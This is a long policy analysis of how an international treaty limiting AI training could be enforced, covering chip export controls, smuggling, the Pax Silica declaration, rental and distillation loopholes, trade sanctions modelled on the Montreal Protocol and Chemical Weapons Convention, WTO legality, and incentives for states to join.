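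A treaty's controls should be harder to evade than American export controls. Smugglers have bought chips in countries that may legally import them and sent them on to China. Under Article VI, inspectors would track the chips in every country allowed to import them, and no other country would receive any. A smuggler would have to steal from a monitored shipment or a declared cluster, and the next inspection should reveal the loss. A non-party might pay smugglers much more because it would have no legal way to buy even a few chips, but few holdouts other than China have the money and trading networks to smuggle chips on a large scale.

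### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration tried to close the route through third countries. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import AI chips freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Nearly all other countries, including India, Switzerland and Yemen, could import only a limited number.

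Each of these middle-tier countries could receive 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. Buyers there could also acquire up to 1,699 without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's cap. A company that met strict security conditions could build up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. The table shows how quickly each allowance could complete a training run if its owner put all the chips in one cluster:

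| Allowance | H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase without a licence | 1,699 | 7 days | 22 months | 9 years |
| Country cap | 49,901 | under 6 hours | 23 days | under 4 months |
| Approved company, end of 2027 | 320,000 | under 1 hour | 4 days | 18 days |

The administration wanted to keep middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10^26 FLOP. The country cap of 49,901 chips could not have done this alone, since that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over three weeks. The framework therefore also restricted where companies could train frontier models and where they could send the weights. If an agreement set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and its members needed six months to react, the cap would have to be about 63 chips, roughly 800 times lower.

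The caps would also have allowed fewer chips with each new generation. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 13,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB300s, and treats this as tightening the rule. For a treaty, the computing capacity would be the same, but a cluster of 13,000 chips is easier to hide than one of 50,000.

The framework's limits on where American companies could put their AI computing power could be useful in a treaty. Companies that wanted general permission to build abroad had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and three-quarters within the top tier, with no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Such a rule would limit how many chips a host government could seize from a single foreign company. The largest owners could still put many chips in one middle-tier country, since 7 percent of five million H100-equivalents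 is 350,000.

CSIS expected the framework to alienate the countries it capped. The capped middle tier included Poland and the Baltic states, which strongly supported American security policy. Malaysia had the most to lose, with data centre capacity on course to rise from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. CSIS thought that capped countries might jointly develop a modest AI industry outside American control. They might also turn to open-weight models, which anyone could download, because the framework exempted these from its restrictions on exporting model weights.

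The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling. The Commerce Department objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage from treating dozens of friendly countries as second-tier. The episode shows that a government can abandon a control that heavily burdens friendly countries before the control has been tried.

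In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped applying a presumption of denial to Chinese orders for NVIDIA's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100, and began reviewing them case by case. Reuters later reported that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong warehouses, nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. If these were sold under licence, this one policy change put about as many chips within China's reach as years of smuggling had. A treaty would make such reversals harder, because a member could not relax its sales rules alone.

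### The November 2026 supply-chain pact

The newest attempt at coordination is the San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed on 15 November 2026 at a meeting of the American-led Pax Silica group. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the signatories named in the State Department's announcement: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which followed the Financial Times, gives the number as nine.

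The signatories agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and the means of manufacturing them, so the category covers chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protections and proposed five working groups, including one on security.

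The United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI supply chain security, but it does not commit them to deny chips to anyone. 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the declaration has no common list of controlled technologies and sets no binding joint limits on exports to China. Article VI would need a common list, binding rules and a body to track sales. The wider Pax Silica group has a similar weakness. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

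The list of signatories is more encouraging than the text. Half of them are countries to which the Diffusion Framework would have capped chip exports (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates), and the United States is now asking them to help protect the supply chain. The Gulf states and India are also among the most likely to stay out of a broad AI agreement. Their cooperation on exports would be valuable even if they never accepted a training limit, because a state that refused to register its own clusters could still stop smugglers from using its ports.

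The original ten did not include two important suppliers. Taiwan, where TSMC makes its chips, belongs to the wider group but did not sign. The Netherlands, home of ASML, joined Pax Silica in June 2026 along with the European Union, Germany and Greece, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that the Dutch, German and Swedish governments and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration within days, although some EU members feared Washington's rules were too broad and might limit Europe's freedom to regulate.

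Funding and implementation are less certain. The State Department announced in March 2026 that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. A second project, the "Silicon Highway", would directly help against smuggling by comparing cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, starting in Panama, to identify suspicious shipments of sensitive goods. The department offered up to $50 million for it, but by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient.

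Pax Silica also aims to reduce its members' dependence on China. An export regime that grew out of it would therefore start without China as a member. If China later joined an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to convert a system designed partly against China into one they ran together.

### Chips already in non-party states

Article VI would leave about 2.1 million H100-equivalents in non-party states even under the broadest likely membership. It also wouldn't cover trade among those states. A non-party state that bought 2 percent of these chips from its neighbours would have 42,000 and could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under five months. Prices would rise once new deliveries stopped, but higher prices would encourage owners in other countries to sell.

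Members could buy the chips from their owners. At $25,000 each, all 2.1 million would cost about $52 billion, and older chips should be cheaper. A purchase programme could start with clusters above 1,000 chips, which can pass the Strict Threshold within two weeks. Owners could refuse, however, and a government that wanted to train a prohibited model would be the least likely to sell. The programme would mainly reduce how many chips such a government could buy from others.

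Members could also withhold repairs, spare parts and software updates. This would cost them little beyond lost service revenue, but it would work slowly and would hurt hospitals and universities as much as it hurt a secret AI project.

### Remote access to members' chips

A state that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in member states, where the MIRI draft would apply the same monitoring and approval requirements to foreign customers as to local ones.

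Monitoring would stop prohibited runs on rented chips, but renting could still free a holdout's own chips for training. Suppose a holdout owns 10,000 H100-equivalents and uses half of them to run AI services for its citizens. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more than three years on the other half. If the holdout moved those services to rented chips in a member state, it could train on all 10,000 of its own chips and finish in 19 months, without breaking any rule on the rented ones.

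Renting computing capacity abroad is already common where countries restrict chip imports. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At about 2 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that could power roughly 300,000 H100s. Inspectors could monitor such a cluster if Malaysia joined an agreement, but otherwise neither the landlord nor the tenant would be obliged to cooperate with them.

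Scher and colleagues mention a ban on renting computing power to non-parties as a possible further step. Members' cloud companies would lose their customers in those countries, and ordinary businesses there would lose access to that computing power. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customer can rent through a company registered in a member state. Members would lose information too, because they can learn something about a holdout's projects from its rental orders but not from work it does on its own chips.

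A cheaper measure is to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large jobs. Belfield would build on similar American requirements and eventually give auditors anonymised records from the largest data centres. Belfield also describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run. Members could limit a rental ban to governments and companies with large unregistered clusters at home. This would close the gap in the example above at much lower cost than a general ban.

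### Distillation from members' models

Export controls on chips don't prevent distillation either, and a holdout may need to collect only a modest number of answers from a member's model. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by further training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger model R1. A holdout that collected that many answers through a thousand customer accounts would need 800 from each, which could easily pass for normal use.

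Scher and colleagues mention banning non-parties from using members' AI models. The ban would have to cover ordinary customers, since a company can't know what someone will do with a model's answer. Members' AI companies would lose those markets, perhaps to a Chinese competitor if China were outside the agreement, and people in non-party states would lose tools they used at work and school. Anyone who could pay an intermediary in a member state would keep access, so a determined government would suffer less than its citizens.

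Companies could instead limit how much output each customer may collect and check the identity of anyone who wants large volumes. These measures would cost far less and would slow distillation, though an organised project could still divide its requests among many accounts. They would not work for open-weight models, which a holdout can query as often as it likes on its own chips. To prevent this, members would have to stop releasing the weights of their strongest models, which would also deny them to researchers and small companies at home.

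## Trade restrictions beyond chips

Parties could also penalise a state for staying outside the agreement, whatever its clusters are doing. They could refuse its AI services, withhold software and raw materials from it, or close their markets to its goods. These measures could persuade a country whose companies depend on exports to join, provided most large markets have already joined. They are much weaker when few countries have joined, or when the outside state sells things members can't do without. They would also have little effect on a government that wanted a secret training run and had no AI exports to lose.

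### What members could stop buying and selling

The MIRI Technical Governance Team would ban imports of AI services to stop foreign firms from undercutting firms in member countries. It would also restrict non-parties' access to inputs and raw materials for the AI supply chain. It would add economic sanctions and visa bans against countries that hold very large numbers of chips and still refuse to join.

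AI services are delivered over the internet, so a government can't stop them at customs. It can instead order banks, app stores and cloud companies to stop dealing with a blacklisted provider. Most businesses would obey, though individuals could get around the ban with a foreign account. Open-weight models are harder to exclude because once a company has downloaded one, it can run the model on its own computers, and there is no further import to block.

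Export controls on software could cover model weights, training code and the programs that make thousands of chips work together. They do little to restrict free software that anyone can already copy, but are more effective for products that need regular updates from the seller. Controls on raw materials work only where members dominate the supply, and China is the dominant supplier of some important materials.

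Members could also slow trade for outsiders. The American-led Pax Silica group plans a scheme called Pax Pass, which The National (2026) describes as pre-approved, faster handling for partners that ship AI supply-chain goods through Panama. A company outside such a scheme could still sell its goods, but shipping them would take longer.

### The middle-power agreement

The draft agreement for middle powers has the fullest set of trade measures. Its drafters consider a country that can neither compete in a race to ASI nor persuade a superpower to stop. Such a country may ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". They think this is a bad bet because it would not stop either superpower from building a system that nobody can control.

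Signatories have no obligations, and antagonise nobody, until together they account for 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The European Union and India together would just pass both tests, with roughly 21 percent of GDP at market exchange rates and 23 percent of population. The population test is harder for rich countries. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia have about 30 percent of GDP but only 9 percent of population, and adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria would still leave them slightly short, so the coalition would probably need India.

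From that point, members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members, and imports of AI services from them. These measures apply to the United States and China from the first day, unless they have joined. Each time a country joins, non-members lose a market and a potential supplier, so staying out should become steadily more expensive.

A second set of penalties depends on which red lines for AI research an outsider crosses. Members agree in advance on these lines and on the response to each. The responses escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. All members would act together, so that outsiders know what to expect and any retaliation falls on the whole coalition.

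The drafters expect much of the pressure on each superpower to join the coalition to come from rivalry with the other. They don't expect the coalition to defeat a superpower economically by itself. Once the coalition is large, either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last one outside would face economic isolation. This could lead both to stop racing each other and rush to join. But the first to join would have to halt its own dangerous AI research while its rival continued, so it would need confidence that sanctions would stop the rival in time.

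The drafters acknowledge that the plan may fail if a government believes ASI is close, because that government might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at permanent dominance. Amadori, who worked on the proposal, told a critic who made this point that the harsher economic measures might at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence more seriously.

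The same critic objected that the United States could induce members to leave one at a time. The draft assumes that members share the harm from retaliation, but the United States can threaten or reward each government separately, and the first to leave might get the best deal. Amadori called this a good point and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. One possible remedy was a very heavy penalty for leaving. Amadori argued that the coalition would ultimately need governments deeply convinced of the danger, because a country that expects to lose its independence under an American-controlled superintelligence would be hard to bribe.

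A heavy exit penalty also discourages governments from joining. The appeal to conviction is more persuasive for current leaders than for their successors, who may win an election by promising cheaper AI. The United States can also apply pressure by cutting off an AI service abroad almost immediately, as it showed with its June 2026 order on foreign access to two Anthropic models, though that order had a different aim.

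The draft's own import rules would hurt members too. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development*, a 2025 paper from Oxford, warns that states without frontier AI become dependent if they adopt American or Chinese systems, and may fall far behind if they limit adoption. An import ban on AI services from both superpowers would greatly increase the second risk. Members would give up the strongest models on the market before the coalition was large enough to affect how anyone trained them.

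### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes a less confrontational way to apply similar pressure. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose AI laws met minimum standards and whose regulators could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies. Uncertified countries would lose AI-related trade with certified ones, including sales of goods "whose supply chains embody AI".

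The possible standards include licences for developing models above a set training size (for example, 10^24 FLOP), for companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would also have to account for all the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models. A certified country would therefore keep something like a registry, though with a much higher threshold than the MIRI draft's 16 H100-equivalents.

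International aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight but can't ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of the international standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, compared with 36 percent in 2012. They add that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure, so the figures are better evidence that countries changed their rules than that they reduced the crime.

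*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes basic from strong enforcement. Under basic enforcement, each certified state would decide for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones. Under strong enforcement, a country would have to write the restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Strong enforcement addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every government would like the others to bear the cost. It makes restricting trade with outsiders the default, and a government would need political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues warn that this also makes the system more fragile. If a key market left, other countries might follow, and only basic enforcement might survive.

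Neither version needs a treaty. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and let their trade rules attract the rest. They would first have to agree on what to certify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions cover similar subjects in similar terms but differ in almost everything else. Of the 17 that define which general-purpose models they regulate, only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical trigger. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, whereas a training limit needs a number that all the jurisdictions accept.

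The scheme covers only civilian AI, which is its largest gap as a way to enforce a training limit. A country could earn a certificate for its companies while its army trained a model of any size. The proposal excludes military AI because arms control would take longer. As a result, even universal certification would leave government clusters unaccounted for.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for penalising outsiders is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, it also barred developing countries with delayed deadlines from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Other parties could still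 export to non-parties, but from that year the exports counted towards their own consumption limits.

Parties later extended the export ban to everyone. The current version, also from UNEP, sets separate dates for each group of chemicals. For the first group, which includes the main CFCs, the rules are as follows, with the closest equivalents in an AI agreement:

| Trade with non-parties | Date in the protocol | Outcome | AI equivalent |
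|---|---|---|---|
| Import of the chemicals | 1 January 1990 | Ban took effect | AI services and model weights from outside |
| Export of the chemicals | 1 January 1993 | Ban took effect | Sales of chips and AI software to outsiders |
| Import of products containing them | Product list due by 1992, ban a year after it took effect | Ban covered goods such as refrigerators | Phones or programs with an outsider's model inside |
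| Import of products made with them | Feasibility decision due by 1994 | Parties never adopted a ban | Cars or drugs designed with an outsider's AI |

The last row shows a problem that jurisdictional certification would also face. A laboratory can test whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but an inspector can't tell from a circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with them. Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that experts found it impracticable to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. Detecting whether a car was designed with an uncertified country's AI would be at least as hard. A rule against goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries should therefore start with AI services and products that contain a model.

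The article also lets parties trade normally with a non-party if they decide that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted the same data as a party. The 1987 text allowed this only for imports, but the current text also covers exports. An AI agreement could offer the same exemption to a state that disliked the treaty but was willing to declare its clusters in a registry and open them to inspection. Another clause treats a party that rejects the controls on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical. An AI agreement could use a similar clause for a party that refused to accept a lower training threshold.

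Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. About 30 parties had ratified it when it entered into force on 1 January 1989, and every country has belonged since 2009. It is hard to establish how much of this growth the protocol's trade rules caused.

Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, gives the trade restrictions much of the credit and observes that parties never had to impose them because the threat was enough. When Russia later warned that it would miss its targets, other parties threatened, more implicitly than openly, to restrict its trade, and this worked, according to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. South Korea is probably the clearest case of a country that joined for trade reasons, since its car and refrigerator manufacturers stood to lose their main export markets.

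But other factors also encouraged countries to join. Ozone depletion threatened every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements. In June 1990 the parties also agreed to pay developing countries' compliance costs. China joined in June 1991, South Korea in February 1992 and India in June 1992, after the offer of money and before the export ban of January 1993. The dates are consistent with either the money or the ban being the reason, and probably both contributed. A country outside an AI agreement would find it harder to comply, because members can't offer it a replacement for superintelligence the way chemical companies could offer new refrigerants.

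### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Its rules on trade with non-parties differ for each:

| Schedule | Examples | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1: few uses except as weapons | Sarin, mustard gas | No transfers from the start |
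| 2: moderate industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | No transfers in either direction from 29 April 2000; end-use certificates before that |
| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

The three-year delay for Schedule 2 gave companies time to find other suppliers and governments time to join. For Schedule 3, the convention required members to consider further measures after five years, but they have not imposed a ban.

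The trade rules did affect one important potential holdout, the United States. In early 1997 the Senate was deeply divided over ratification. The main American chemical industry association supported it, warning that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, five days before it entered into force. Senators also had security reasons to approve it, but the threat to exports gave supporters a powerful domestic ally in the chemical industry.

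Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention rose from 87 states in April 1997 to more than 190. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed outside for nearly three decades, even though they lost trade in Schedule 2 chemicals. Syria joined in 2013 only after it used sarin and the United States threatened to bomb it. The trade rules worked well on countries that exported chemicals and had no strong wish for chemical weapons, but poorly on governments that saw the weapons as important to their security. A state that stays outside an AI agreement might well resemble those governments.

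An AI agreement could use a similar scale. Members might immediately ban all transfers of frontier model weights to non-parties, ban AI services after a few years' notice, and allow exports of ordinary software with a declaration of who will use it. This would be much less disruptive than a single rule for everything, and easier for companies to support. AI services would cause most of the disputes, because a chatbot that helps with homework can also write code for training AI models.

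### When the threat of sanctions works

A small example shows why membership matters so much. Suppose ten identical countries are considering a training limit. Each country that accepts it loses 5 but makes the world safer, which benefits every country, including itself, by 1. If all ten join, each gains 10 and loses 5, so each is 5 better off. But whatever the others do, each country does better by 4 if it stays out, because joining would bring it a gain of only 1 and a loss of 5. All ten may therefore stay out and gain nothing.

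Now suppose that members refuse all trade with outsiders, and that each broken trade link costs the two countries concerned 1 each. If k other countries are members, an outsider gains k from their restraint and loses k in trade, which leaves it with 0. If it joins, it gains k + 1 from the restraint of all members, pays 5, and loses 9 − k in trade with those still outside. Its total is 2k − 13:

| Other countries already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
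|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | +5 | 0 |

Every remaining country wants to join once seven others are members, but every member wants to leave if fewer than seven others are members. Barrett compares joining such a treaty to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most of the others do. The same rule can therefore lead to full membership or none, depending on how many countries join together at the start.

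A minimum-participation clause solves the problem of getting the first countries to ratify. If the agreement takes effect only after eight ratifications, a country risks nothing by ratifying early. Once eight have ratified, each is better off by 1, and the last two have good reason to follow. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) found that such a clause, combined with a credible threat of sanctions, may sustain full cooperation, and that no country then restricts trade. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) concludes that without sanctions, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the problem, even three can be too many or 200 can still count as small.

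Outsiders must also believe that members will carry out their threat to refuse trade, which costs members money too. The threat is credible when refusing costs members less than leakage, the loss of business to countries without the rules. Suppose that if trade stays open, unregulated foreign AI companies will take business worth 2.5 from each member, whether those companies come from one country or several. With eight members and two outsiders, refusing to trade with the outsiders costs each member 2, so members do better to refuse. With seven members and three outsiders, refusing costs each member 3, so members do better to keep trading, and the threat is not credible.

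The Montreal Protocol set such a minimum by requiring at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. The middle-power agreement starts with 20 percent of world GDP and population, which is a poor measure of its share of AI. A founding group of the EU and India would have Europe's roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing power plus India's share. In the example, two countries out of ten would lose heavily by starting alone. Real middle powers would give up less than the example assumes by accepting a training limit, since few of them train frontier models. But they would lose more from a trade dispute with the United States or China.

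An AI agreement that copied the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule, measured by the location of computing power, could not start without the United States, which has about 72 percent of AI computing power. The MIRI draft also sets a very high minimum for participation in effect, because it relies on two superpowers as founders.

William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) studied a milder penalty. Club members would set a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, so nobody would need to calculate the carbon emitted in making each product. In a model with 15 regions, a club without penalties barely cut emissions, but a club with small tariffs kept a large membership. The tariff had to rise with the carbon price, and at the highest price Nordhaus tested, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

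An AI club could similarly put a flat tariff on all goods from non-parties, so its members would not have to detect AI in a supply chain. But the tariff would also punish farmers and textile workers for their government's AI policy. Nordhaus's result about high carbon prices suggests that a strict training limit would need much harsher penalties than a loose one, because members give up more. Barrett points out that larger penalties are less credible, since they usually do more damage to the countries that impose them.

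Models with unequal countries give less encouraging results. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) simulates two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer. The threat of an embargo stabilised the agreement in some cases, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. Countries are far more unequal in AI than in fuel use, so a result that holds for ten identical countries may not hold for an AI agreement.

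### A holdout that others depend on

The example changes if the last country outside is a major supplier. Suppose nine countries have joined, and losing the tenth country's goods would lower each member's payoff by 6 instead of 1. If the members refuse to trade with it, each gains 9 from the members' restraint, gives up 5 and loses 6, ending up with −2. If they keep trading and accept losing business to its AI companies, each ends up with +1.5. The supplier can work this out too, so it can ignore the threat to stop trading.

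China has leverage against restrictions on AI chips through its control of some crucial materials. It supplies about 90 percent of the world's processed rare earths and rare-earth magnets, according to Fortune's *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica AI* (2025), and restricted exports in response to American chip controls. In 2025, according to Brookings, the United States began to require licences for sales of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China, then reversed the decision within months. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, connected the reversal to a deal on magnets.

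Members could limit the damage by banning only the holdout's AI services and continuing to buy its minerals. That would make the threat easier to carry out but less painful for the holdout, which could still withhold the minerals in retaliation. Stockpiles and new mines would help more, though a processing industry takes years to build. This is another reason an agreement with China as a founder would have much stronger trade measures than one aimed at bringing China in.

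The United States would be an even harder target for middle powers. They rely on it for AI services, cloud computing and software, and in many cases for defence. Some members have leverage of their own, such as the Netherlands in lithography, but using it would invite retaliation in all these areas.

### Whether trade law allows it

Nearly all the relevant countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its agreement on goods, the GATT, generally forbids members to discriminate between other members (Article I) or to ban imports and exports (Article XI). Banning a member's goods because that member hasn't joined an AI treaty would break both rules unless an exception applied.

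Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection for local industry. WTO judges consider how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think AI trade controls based on international standards would probably pass if they effectively reduce the risk. A small coalition would find that condition hard to meet. If countries with a fifth of world GDP banned American AI services and American companies continued training, the ban would contribute little to safety.

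The closest precedent for certifying countries is a WTO dispute over shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim of the ban but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The United States had required every exporting country to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, and had refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. It then agreed to accept programmes of comparable effectiveness, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised rules. The United States relied on an exception for natural resources, but the same test for discrimination applies to measures that protect human life.

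AI subscriptions are services, which come under a separate agreement, the GATS. It also forbids discrimination between foreign countries, but a member has to open its market only in the sectors it has listed. Most countries made their lists in the 1990s, and lawyers could disagree about which entry covers a chatbot. The GATS has similar exceptions for life and health and for public morals. In 2005 the United States defended its restrictions on foreign online gambling on moral grounds but lost, in part because its law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. An AI agreement would face the same objection if a member banned foreign models above the training limit but tolerated its own.

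Both agreements also have a security exception, Article XXI in the GATT. It lets a country take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but outside matters such as arms and nuclear materials, it applies only in war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022, another panel rejected the United States' security defence of its steel tariffs. Members would have a stronger case against a country racing towards ASI than against one that merely declined to sign. A UN Security Council resolution would settle the matter, since the exception also covers duties under the UN Charter, but a superpower could veto it.

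The risk of a WTO challenge may matter less than it seems. Barrett considers it fairly obvious that the Montreal Protocol's trade rules violate the principle of non-discrimination, yet no country had complained to the WTO when Barrett wrote, and soon few countries remained outside the protocol. The WTO's Appellate Body has also lacked the judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave it unresolved. A superpower facing a ban from middle powers would probably retaliate directly instead of waiting years for a ruling.

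Members could still make their rules legally safer by combining Montreal's exemption with the lesson of the shrimp case. A non-party that declared its clusters and admitted inspectors would keep its market access, and so would an individual company that did this in a country whose government refused. The exemption for companies would show judges that members had offered a less restrictive alternative. It would also reveal some clusters outside the agreement, mostly those of companies with customers abroad, but members would still have to find clusters whose owners sold nothing abroad.

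## Incentives to join

Trade penalties put little pressure on a state that exports almost nothing related to AI. Members would have to offer such a state benefits for joining, and the drafts promise less than their commentaries suggest. The binding text of the MIRI draft lets a state that joins keep its chips and buy more under supervision. That would probably attract a country whose data centre business needs new chips, but it would do little for one that owns a few hundred chips and can rent any others it needs.

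### What the drafts offer

| Offer | Status in the MIRI draft | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Owning and running AI chips | Binding (Articles I and VII) | Owners must switch chips off if the technical body can't verify their use |
| Buying chips from members | Binding (Article VI) | Approval is presumed, but no quantity is guaranteed |
| Paying for the technical body | Binding (Article III) | Executive Council members fund its regular budget; each party pays its own costs at home |
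| Use of other members' clusters | Commentary only | No amount, price or priority |
| Technical help and cost-sharing for poorer states | Commentary only | No fund and no named payer |
| Security | A brief mention in the main paper | No promise to defend a member |
| Use of other members' AI models | No right (Article XIII) | The model's owner decides |

Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of the MIRI draft agreement on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), including its passage on sharing the benefits of peaceful technology. The NPT also includes that promise in a binding article, but the MIRI draft doesn't, so a government that joined and received no help would have no provision to invoke.

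Even the right to own chips has conditions. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips, and the permitted verification methods include hardware that lets the Executive Council switch chips off remotely.

Belfield proposes offering members access to state-of-the-art chips and an international agency that would promote AI, share its benefits and check safeguards. The agency's duties are copied from the IAEA's statute. Belfield argues that continued access is a strong inducement because chips go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile doesn't stay useful for long. This works if the rest of the world keeps buying faster chips. The MIRI draft restricts research into faster AI chips, so the old chips of a state that stayed out would remain competitive for longer, and the right to buy new ones would be worth less.

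### A state with few chips

A hypothetical country might have 500 H100-equivalents, divided among a university, a telecoms company and a group of hospitals, with each cluster above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. If the country joined, it would have to declare all three clusters and probably move them into one monitored building, though the owners could still use them remotely. It would also need an agency to keep track of its AI researchers and penalise banned work.

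In return it could buy more chips. But the draft already lets non-parties rent chips in member states, so the country gains only what it saves by owning chips instead of renting them. Suppose that owning saves $0.50 per chip for each hour of use and that membership costs the government $5 million a year. (Both figures are assumptions.) With N chips running all year, the country's annual gain from joining is

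N × 8,760 × $0.50 − $5 million

With 500 chips it would lose $2.8 million a year. It would break even at about 1,140 chips, and with 5,000 it would gain $17 million.

If a common fund paid the $5 million compliance cost, the country with 500 chips would gain $2.2 million a year. Without the fund, a member discount of $0.50 an hour on about 640 chips rented year-round would cover the country's $2.8 million annual loss. Paying the compliance costs of a hundred such countries would take $500 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of the $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest in 2026.

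The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate partly because members have to monitor the states outside. This burden is heaviest at the start, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. The treaty text largely removes it, because it encourages parties to help detect dangerous work in non-parties but doesn't oblige them to. The team also expects the founders to do much of the early monitoring, which would leave less work for later members and so gives a small state a reason to wait. Members could counter this by reserving more cluster time for states that join in the first year or two.

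Many poor countries have no cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so they would have almost nothing to declare in the registry. Their membership would still be useful because it would close their territory to companies looking for somewhere to train AI models without limits.

### A state that hosts foreign-owned clusters

A hypothetical host state has 100,000 H100-equivalents owned by an American company that plans to install 300,000 more. The United States has joined the agreement. The host earns $0.30 per chip-hour from electricity sales, land and taxes, and a tenth of the chips fail each year. If the host stays out of the agreement, the export rules stop all new deliveries, including replacements.

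| Host's choice | H100-equivalents after five years | Host's yearly income by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 59,000 | $155 million |
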